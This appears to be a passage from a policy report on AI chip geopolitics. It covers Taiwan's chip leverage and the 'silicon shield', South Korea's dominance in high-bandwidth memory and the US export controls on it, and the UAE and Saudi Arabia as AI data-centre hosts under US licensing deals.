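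Taiwan also limits what its own companies may build abroad. Chipmakers need government approval for large foreign investments, and in late 2025 officials said that overseas plants would have to stay two generations behind the best process in Taiwan (the "N-2" rule). Arizona's schedule seems to fit, since its 3-nanometre plant is due to open in 2027, when Taiwan should already be making chips at 2 and 1.6 nanometres. But a plant two generations behind can still make very useful AI processors. The H200, for example, uses a process from the same family as the one Arizona already runs. The rule therefore protects Taiwan's technical lead more than it keeps customers dependent.

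Taiwan has tried at least once to use chip exports as diplomatic leverage. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been pressing Taiwan to move its representative office out of the capital, Pretoria. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including chips, would need prior approval. It suspended the measure within days, saying it wanted to leave room for talks. South Africa makes no advanced chips and buys few, so it had little to lose, and it could probably have bought many of the products from distributors elsewhere. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a Taiwanese embargo would do to a large customer.

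### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, which argued that Taiwan's electronics industry protects it from a Chinese attack. The argument has five premises:

1. China and the United States both need chips that only Taiwan can make in quantity.
2. A war or blockade would stop production, and nobody could replace it for years.
3. That loss gives Beijing a reason not to attack.
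4. It also gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan.
5. These reasons are strong enough to affect what the two governments decide.

China is becoming less dependent on Taiwan for advanced chips. Chips and electronic components still make up more than 80 percent of Taiwan's exports to China, according to 蕃新聞, so a war would disrupt many Chinese factories. But American rules that keep Chinese designers out of TSMC's most advanced plants also reduce what China would lose if those plants closed. A halt in Taiwanese production could even help China relative to the United States in AI, because the United States would lose the source of most of its AI processors while China would keep SMIC.

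The claim that production would stop is the best supported of the five. Factories in Taiwan depend on imported fuel, Japanese photoresist that keeps for only months, American software and visits from ASML's engineers. An occupying army could not run the factories without these supplies and services. However, China could apply pressure without stopping production, such as by conducting customs inspections of ships bound for Taiwan, and the shield protects much less against that.

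It is harder to judge whether the loss of Taiwan's chips would deter Beijing from invading. China's claim to Taiwan is about sovereignty and decades older than TSMC, which Taiwan set up in 1987. China did not invade before then either, and the difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of war with the United States can explain much of its restraint since. Chips may have made Beijing more cautious, but nobody can say by how much.

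Washington has deliberately left vague whether it would defend Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms but doesn't promise to fight for it. The US need for Taiwan's chips is a reason to defend the island but also a reason to move production somewhere safer, which Washington has been doing through trade policy.

In January 2026 Taiwanese companies committed to invest at least $250 billion directly in American chip, energy and AI capacity, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). Taiwan added credit guarantees that brought the total to as much as $500 billion, according to E&E News' *Trump administration finalizes trade agreement with Taiwan*. The agreement signed in February capped US tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. It also promised Taiwanese chips the most favourable treatment under Section 232, the US law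 for national security tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). Under the January terms, companies that build chip plants in the United States can import a limited amount free of Section 232 duties, and the limit rises with the capacity they build.

The two governments still disagree about how much should move. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected differences over chip manufacturing to continue after the agreement. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, presented the deal as the start of a high-tech partnership, according to a news report on the website of Vietnam's WTO Center. A plant in Arizona may give American politicians a stake in TSMC, but it doesn't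 give them much reason to defend Taiwan if the plant can run without the island. The plant can't yet run fully without Taiwan. Even under TSMC's own plan, about 70 percent of its newest capacity would remain there, and new plants take years to build.

The shield is supposed to work without Taiwan threatening anyone. A threat to stop shipments would be much weaker, because it would mainly affect the United States, which Taiwan needs for its defence. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from customers in North America. At its 2025 sales of about $122 billion, a six-month halt would cost TSMC about $61 billion in sales, equivalent to roughly 7 percent of Taiwan's annual GDP, before counting losses to its suppliers. The United States would probably lose more in absolute terms, but it could respond by withholding arms. Taiwan therefore meets Dylan's condition of controlling something hard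 to replace, but it clearly fails the condition of being able to withstand escalation.

Taiwan's position also gained it little on tariffs, since its 15 percent rate was the same as Japan's and South Korea's. The Supreme Court's ruling that month removed the legal basis for the "reciprocal" tariffs anyway. Taiwan may have done better on the pace of relocation, as it has kept its newest processes at home so far, though TSMC also has business reasons for developing them near its main research centre.

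### Taiwan's status and its place in treaties

The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has not ruled out using force, though it has never governed the island. The government in Taipei, whose formal name is the Republic of China, governs Taiwan and several smaller islands and says that neither side is subordinate to the other. The United States recognises Beijing as the sole legal government of China and acknowledges Beijing's position on Taiwan without endorsing it. About a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei.

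In 1971 UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the People's Republic. Beijing holds that the resolution settled Taiwan's status, while Washington and Taipei say it decided only who represents China. In practice Taiwan can't join the UN or its specialised agencies, and it could not normally sign a treaty open only to UN members. Taiwan is also not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, although its own control list copies much of Wassenaar's.

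Governments have found ways around this. The American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's representative office in the United States concluded the 2026 trade agreement, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The agreement defines Taiwan's side as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", the name Taiwan uses in the World Trade Organization.

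Nuclear inspections are a close model for how a treaty on AI could include Taiwan. Taiwan is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party. Fisheries law offers another model. A 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks also covers "fishing entities", and under a later convention on Pacific tuna, Taiwan takes part in the commission and accepts its rules as a fishing entity, without being recognised as a state. An agreement to limit AI chips would need a similar arrangement, because TSMC's production records would be among the best evidence of how many chips exist. Beijing would have to accept the wording, and Taipei would have to accept inspections under an agreement it might have had little part in negotiating.

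## South Korea: high-bandwidth memory

TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish most advanced AI processors, and South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make about four-fifths of the world's supply. This gives South Korea leverage with the American companies that want HBM. But both firms also run large memory plants in China that depend on American tools and Beijing's goodwill, so Washington and Beijing can each put pressure on South Korea.

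### Why processors wait for memory

An AI model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, sit in memory, and the processor has to fetch them before it can use them. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in all. To write one token, roughly a short word, the processor reads every parameter once and does about two operations with each. On an H200 this takes:

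reading: 70 gigabytes ÷ 4,800 gigabytes per second ≈ 14.6 milliseconds

arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds

The arithmetic units would sit idle 99 percent of the time. Data centres reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, because the processor can then read the parameters once for all of them. But the processor also keeps a record of each conversation in memory and rereads it for every token, so more users mean more reading and more storage. Training leaves the units idle less because it handles text in large batches, but it also needs fast memory.

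HBM is fast mainly because it is wide. An ordinary memory module sends data over 64 wires, while a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, has 2,048. At the standard speed of 8 gigabits per second on each wire, and with 8 bits to the byte, one stack delivers:

2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second

A circuit board cannot carry that many wires, so the stack has to sit within millimetres of the processor, on the sheet of silicon wiring TSMC makes.

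### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer grinds each die thinner than a human hair, etches thousands of holes through it, fills them with copper and stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die that controls the traffic. A bad layer usually ruins the stack, so small failure rates add up:

share of good stacks = (share of layers that succeed)^(number of layers)

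A 12-layer stack works 89 percent of the time if 99 percent of layers succeed, but only 69 percent of the time if 97 percent do. Heat is another problem, because DRAM loses its contents faster when hot and the lower layers can cool only through the ones above them.

Nvidia also tests each supplier's stacks for months before it buys them. Samsung needed more than a year to get its previous generation, HBM3E, approved. In June 2026, the market researcher TrendForce found that SK hynix was struggling to align HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). SK hynix moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary DRAM. Samsung had been shipping HBM4 since February.

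### Market shares, prices and contracts

Samsung's early start changed the ranking. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue from Korean export statistics and put Samsung ahead for the first time in the AI boom. The table also gives shares of all DRAM, based on TrendForce figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

| Company | HBM revenue share, Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | HBM revenue, Q3 2026 (estimate) | Share of all DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
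|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% | $7.6 billion | 28.7% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% | $8.7 billion | 37.8% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | No estimate | 20.6% |

The bank UBS expects Samsung to supply 41 percent of HBM capacity shipped in 2027 and SK hynix 39 percent. The leading company may keep changing, but the two South Korean companies' combined share has stayed near 80 percent.

Memory of every kind is expensive. DRAM revenue rose 24.5 percent in the third quarter to $192.6 billion, and TrendForce expects contract prices, including those for HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth. Long-term contracts with price caps now cover about half of purchases, which slows the increase. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that SK hynix has such agreements with 14 major customers and earned an 80 percent operating margin in the third quarter. But prices for NAND, the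 flash memory used for storage, fell in November, and TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027.

### What a Korean halt would stop

Nvidia's Rubin processor carries eight stacks of HBM4. Bernstein estimates that the Korean firms sold $16.3 billion of HBM in the third quarter, or about $65 billion a year at that rate. The firms publish neither stack counts nor prices, so estimating how many stacks they sold requires assuming a price. Trade press reports in late 2025 put HBM4 a little above $500 a stack and older types lower, and prices have probably risen since.

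| Assumed price per stack | Korean stacks a year | Processors they would equip, at eight each |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 163 million | 20 million |
| $500 | 130 million | 16 million |
| $700 | 93 million | 12 million |

The middle row suggests that about 16 million processors a year could not be built as designed without Korean memory. Micron is the main substitute. If it still sells $18 of HBM for every $83 the Korean firms sell, as it did in the second quarter, it makes about 28 million stacks a year, enough for 3.5 million processors. A halt in Korean supply would therefore cut the world's yearly total from nearly 20 million processors to 3.5 million. If Micron raised its output by half, the total would be about 5.3 million.

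Micron could make more HBM over time. HBM is less than a tenth of its DRAM revenue on these figures, so it has many ordinary DRAM lines to convert. But HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and new stacking lines take a year or more to build. Converting lines would also reduce the supply of ordinary DRAM, which servers need and which is already short. Nvidia could make more processors from the same HBM supply by putting four stacks on each instead of eight, but the processors would be slower.

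Chinese memory makers would do little to reduce American dependence on Korean HBM, because their stacks would go into Chinese processors. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for roughly 250,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each. China therefore needs Korean HBM even more than the United States does, but since December 2024 China has been able to buy it legally only inside finished processors.

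### The controls on HBM for China

The BIS rule that tightened US control of foreign toolmakers in December 2024 also created a licence requirement for HBM, with a presumption of denial for China. BIS measures a stack by its bandwidth density, meaning its bandwidth divided by its area, and sets the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. HBM2E, an older type that Samsung was selling to Chinese customers, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimetres:

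460 ÷ 110 ≈ 4.2

Every stack then in production exceeded the limit. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to stacks made in South Korea, so BIS did not need the country to pass its own law. Analysts estimated at the time that Samsung made about a fifth of its HBM sales in China, while SK hynix sold most of its output to Nvidia.

The rule treats HBM mounted beside a processor as part of that processor. An H200 that BIS licenses for China arrives with six stacks of HBM, yet Huawei can't buy the same stacks for its own chips. The control mostly restrains Chinese processor makers, and Korean memory still reaches Chinese data centres whenever Washington approves the sale of an American processor there.

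The controls also came late. SemiAnalysis estimated that before the ban, Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. As that stock runs down, the supply of HBM probably limits Huawei's output more than the supply of processor dies from SMIC.

Samsung follows new US rules quickly. By the time BIS's tighter foundry controls took effect on 19 November 2026, Samsung and TSMC had both told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop until licences came through. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), citing the Financial Times, names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as the Samsung customers affected. Nobody has confirmed how many chips the pause affected.

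South Korea's government has more influence over know-how. In December 2025 Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, over the leak of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. American rules on goods don't stop an engineer from carrying process recipes to a new job in China, so Washington relies on Korean police and courts to stop such transfers.

### Korean factories that need American permission

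Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, China. SK hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020 as part of a $9 billion deal. These plants don't make HBM, but they account for a large part of both companies' ordinary memory. They use tools from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA and need a steady supply of American spare parts.

The United States has shortened and narrowed the plants' permissions.

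| Period | How American tools reached the plants |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year waivers |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Open-ended "validated end-user" status, with no licence for most items |
| 2026 | Annual licences with quantity limits |
| 2027 | SK hynix was still negotiating a licence for Dalian in November 2026 |

Under validated end-user status, BIS vetted a plant once, and suppliers could then ship eligible items to it without separate licences. All three plants had this status (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*). BIS withdrew it in August 2025, calling it a Biden-era loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. BIS promised licences to keep existing plants running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned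 Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). The first annual licences arrived just before the old status expired, according to Reuters' *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

SK hynix then tried to bargain through its American subsidiary, Solidigm, which planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and made the project conditional on getting more American tools for Dalian. SK hynix had left a building there, finished in 2023, partly empty during a slump in memory prices, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*. Solidigm argued that extra output from Dalian would help pay for the New York plants. SK hynix told Reuters it was not seeking to expand capacity, but that seems inconsistent with asking to fill the building.

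Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appeared excited about the investment, but Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler held to the August 2025 policy, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department never formally refused the licences. They were still pending when Solidigm gave up the New York project on 4 December, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). One of its sources said the weaker NAND market also contributed to the decision.

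The same week, Washington increased the pressure to build in the United States. The US Trade Representative found that South Korea's excess manufacturing capacity burdened American commerce and proposed considering duties of up to 25 percent (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). It put Samsung and SK hynix's combined share of the DRAM market above 70 percent, compared with TrendForce's figure of 66.5 percent for the third quarter. President Trump separately warned companies without American plants of tariffs as high as 300 percent. SK hynix is building a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but mass production there is not due until the second half of 2029, and the company has announced no American plant to make the DRAM dies.

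China can put pressure on the same companies. It took more than half of South Korea's chip exports in 2024, according to Tran. In December 2026 it drafted a rule that would require a licence to export the technology for bonding memory wafers together. The rule could block patent deals that Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly made with YMTC, China's main NAND maker, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). The draft also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips.

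Both companies are hedging. They are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, while Western tools are still available, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). They are also testing Chinese tools, which cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). If they buy Chinese tools in quantity, American controls will have given Chinese toolmakers two of the industry's most demanding customers.

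The MATCH Act would add to these burdens. Even with its exception for existing foreign-owned plants, it could put pressure on Seoul to restrict Korean toolmakers' sales to China, according to Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*. But it could also help Samsung and SK hynix keep their lead by slowing CXMT and YMTC, as 고 (2026) notes in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*.

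### South Korea's own compute

South Korea wants to use AI processors as well as supply parts for them. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 processors. Samsung, SK Group, the carmaker Hyundai and the government would each get up to 50,000, and the internet company Naver 60,000. At eight stacks per processor, the order needs about 2.1 million stacks of HBM, which Korean factories make in roughly six days on the middle estimate above. The memory goes abroad, mostly to Taiwan, and comes back inside processors that cost many times as much as the memory.

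The government also pays for a national model programme. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, to build models from scratch that perform at least 95 percent as well as leading foreign ones. It gives the teams processors and data and drops the weaker ones in stages. It made the first cut in January 2026, dropping NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver's model had reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, and so failed the programme's test of independence. Tran links the national models to a wider sovereign AI strategy with a growth fund of 100 trillion won, about $75 billion.

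These plans make South Korea less dependent on American AI models but more dependent on Nvidia. A Korean ministry that runs a Korean model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that an American company will suddenly cut off access, but the machines come from Nvidia, as does most of the software that developers write for. Nam reports that even the possible departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worried its Korean partner companies. The Korean chip designers Rebellions, whose chips Samsung manufactures, and FuriosaAI, which uses TSMC, offer a partial alternative, but neither start-up sells nearly enough to replace an order of 260,000 processors.

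South Korea's processor purchases weaken its bargaining position with Washington more in a long dispute than in a short one, because the processors it already owns would keep working after a supply cutoff.

### What delay has won Seoul

Tran sees South Korea's caution as a source of bargaining power. On this account, Seoul postpones firm commitments to the United States and China, and each holds back because pushing too hard might drive Seoul towards the other. The main evidence is the waivers for the companies' plants in China, which gave the companies time to move investment before they had to choose.

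The waivers allowed more than three years of nearly normal operation. But Washington had its own reasons to grant them, since a shutdown would have raised memory prices for American buyers, and it ended them without visible fear of Seoul's response. Delay has also hurt Korean toolmakers, which missed the exemption from the December 2024 rule that their Dutch and Japanese competitors received.

James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington needs Korean companies. The HBM figures support this, but the Solidigm talks show that being needed can give a company little leverage in a negotiation. SK hynix offered one of the largest chip investments in the United States and still did not get licences for one building in Dalian. However, that was an inducement offered by a company. No Korean government is known to have threatened to withhold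 HBM, which would be a stronger tool but remains untested.

That threat would meet two of Dylan's three conditions for leverage better than most. HBM is hard to replace, and withholding it would cost South Korea little at first. HBM brings in only about 13 percent of the two firms' DRAM revenue, and they could move some lines to ordinary DRAM while the shortage lasts, as SK hynix did in 2026. If a six-month halt stopped eight million processors worth $30,000 each, American designers would lose $240 billion in sales. Buyers would also be affected within months.

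South Korea does not meet the third condition, the ability to withstand escalation. Its memory plants in South Korea and China use American tools, parts and software, which Washington could withhold. About 28,500 American troops also help defend the country against North Korea. Halting memory shipments would break SK hynix's long-term contracts and send customers to Micron, giving it reason to expand. Seoul's caution has mostly gained time and exceptions for its companies, and Washington has been able to revoke the exceptions.

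## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: hosting data centres

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia matter to frontier AI as host states, which house large AI data centres, usually filled with foreign-designed chips. Unlike Taiwan and South Korea, which matter because of what their companies make, neither country makes any part of an AI processor. Both have plenty of energy and money, but they need the US government's permission to import the chips.

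### What a host offers

An Nvidia GB300, the processor in many of the Gulf's current plans, draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 200 megawatts. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, the state controls the grid, the land and often the developer. One government can therefore coordinate all three and avoid the long wait for a grid connection that is common in the United States.

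At full size, the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is most of what the country's four nuclear reactors produce, and its existing power is already in use, so the UAE will have to build new plants.

The two governments also advertised the UAE's location. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A signal in optical fibre takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, compared with about 100 milliseconds for 10,000 kilometres. Few chatbot users would notice the difference, because an answer often takes seconds to finish.

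The two countries' money may be a scarcer asset than their capacity to host data centres. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund holds about $900 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, was an early backer of Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

Neither country makes advanced chips or trains frontier models. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, built Jais. Fortune (2024) described Jais as the leading Arabic-language model, but it was never close to the best American systems.

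### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use a formula to set how much compute each country could host. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub.

| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea | Exempt from the licence |
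| Capped | Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Malaysia | A national limit for 2025 to 2027 |
| Barred | China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Applications normally refused |

The national limit was a TPP of 790 million. At about 15,800 for each H200, that allowed:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H200s

A government that promised to protect the chips could have had its limit doubled. BIS would also usually have refused to allow exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models outside the favoured group.

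BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 15 May, the day companies would have had to start complying, President Trump unveiled a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

AI Frontiers interprets the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to build a sphere of influence by attaching conditions to chip exports. The deals that replaced it have the same aim but follow no set formula. Under the rule, the UAE would have faced the same cap as scores of poorer countries. A rich government can get more in a negotiation by offering more, but American officials can change the terms at any time.

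### The permissions that replaced it

The May 2025 framework would reportedly let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027, and possibly 2030, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

Over three years, that makes 1.5 million chips, thirty times the cap. The real difference was smaller because the Diffusion Rule gave approved data-centre companies separate allowances. *American National Security For Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats critical of the deals, cites an estimate that withdrawing the rule tripled or quadrupled what the UAE could receive.

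Washington then released the chips in much smaller steps. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members are mostly close US allies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) still requires a licence for AI chip exports to the country, except to named recipients.

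| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | No | Not applicable |

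Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so exporters can't rely on the buyer's status alone. BIS's May 2026 guidance on foreign units of Chinese companies also covers the UAE, according to Mondaq.

Saudi Arabia has no such status, and Humain depends on individual licences. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Mohammed Soliman, who thinks Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

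### What exists so far

Press releases about data centres in the Gulf conflate announced capacity, capacity with chips allocated to it, and operating capacity, and the differences between them are large.

| Project | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished, not yet in service |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 gigawatt, for $30 billion | Includes the 200 megawatts above |
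| Humain's overall plan | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 | One 100-megawatt Riyadh site at tender in October |
| Humain and xAI | 500 megawatts | Announced November 2025 |
| Humain and Nvidia | Up to 84 megawatts, about 27,000 processors | First phase due by the end of 2026, large deployments from mid-2027 |

G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, has finished the first two buildings and is commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman should follow, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). The first 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned campus. The UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026 in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, but that now looks out of reach.

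The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 would not have filled even those two buildings. At 2 kilowatts each, they would use about 70 megawatts, or 140 if the Commerce Department was counting Nvidia's two-processor modules. The July rule removed the 35,000-chip limit, so until April 2027 G42 is limited more by time than by permission. Filling all 5 gigawatts would take about 2.5 million chips, or five years at 500,000 a year.

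Saudi Arabia is further behind, and money is part of the reason. Its data centres of all kinds had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. The Public Investment Fund, which set up Humain in May 2025, now wants its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is preparing a stock-market listing and seeking $2.5 billion from investors for new data centres.

In November 2026, Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a state infrastructure fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million is for processors, enough for roughly 25 megawatts, and the rest pays for grid connections sized for up to 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the same loan amount per megawatt, the chips for Humain's 2030 target would need about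 $22 billion in loans.

Humain has customers. Its October deal with Nvidia includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American company, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius is the first customer for a planned campus on the Red Sea coast. The $1 billion Riyadh project, which could double to 200 megawatts, had no builder when MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) appeared in October. Humain says it wants to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (about 1.2 gigawatts), far more than Washington has publicly approved.

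### What Washington asks in return

The oldest condition is distance from Huawei. G42 once ran on Huawei equipment, and American officials thought it was too close to Beijing. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." The company removed the Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a board seat under an assurance agreement backed by the US and UAE governments. Under the 2025 framework, the UAE as a whole agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

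The UAE and the United States agreed to reserve the campus's compute for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and to check who these providers' customers are.

The US Commerce Department has said little about security, only that the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 runs licensed chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of compliance rules approved by the US government, according to Fast Company Middle East. It is also piloting a monitoring system that gives American officials a live view of its clusters. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload cryptographically. That should make it hard for an unapproved user to use the chips unnoticed, but it can't easily show who is behind an approved customer, which is the problem TSMC had with Sophgo.

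In exchange for chips, the UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. It renewed the promise in July, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

Under the newest and most far-reaching demand, G42 must become an American company to keep buying chips without a licence after April 2027. Its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake, according to a Bloomberg report discussed in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares, so American investment alone has not been enough. BIS can take an American company off its list as easily as an Emirati one, so TNW overstates the effect of American ownership when it argues that it would turn a licence into a property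 right.

AI Frontiers predicted that if the great powers treated AI mainly as something to sell, a middle power would need only a steady income to get chips. The UAE has one of the highest incomes per person in the world, but its leading AI company may still have to change its corporate nationality to get them.

### The argument over hosting

Supporters call the policy "compute diplomacy", a term used in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). They expect countries that build on American chips and cloud services to stay close to Washington. Soliman adds that Gulf data centres tied to American firms could outgrow China's efforts to spread its own AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners who have capital and energy. He now advises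 Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE, so he has an interest in the policy.

If Washington had refused to sell advanced processors to the Gulf, the region would probably have ended up with fewer chips rather than Chinese ones. China could not have supplied anything like 500,000 a year, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and has many customers at home. Supporters of the sales rely heavily on the argument that the Gulf would otherwise turn to China. That argument is stronger for telecoms networks, cloud services and AI models, which Chinese companies can supply in quantity, and it will get stronger for chips if Huawei's output grows.

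Critics worry first about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them. Stealing hardware from a large, monitored site would be hard because a GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne and runs on liquid cooling, and an inspector can count racks. Renting time on the chips through a front company is easier, and BIS wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access to stop Chinese companies from doing this.

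Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee doubt that G42 has cut its ties to China. They cite reports that US intelligence found the company supplying technology that improved Chinese missiles, and that it moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut those ties.

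The Democrats also suspect corruption. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Helberg rejected the idea that the later chip approvals were given in return, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, and there has been no finding of misconduct. The November 2025 approval gave Saudi Arabia's Humain exactly what it gave G42, which fits a general policy of selling to the Gulf, but only the UAE got the July upgrade.

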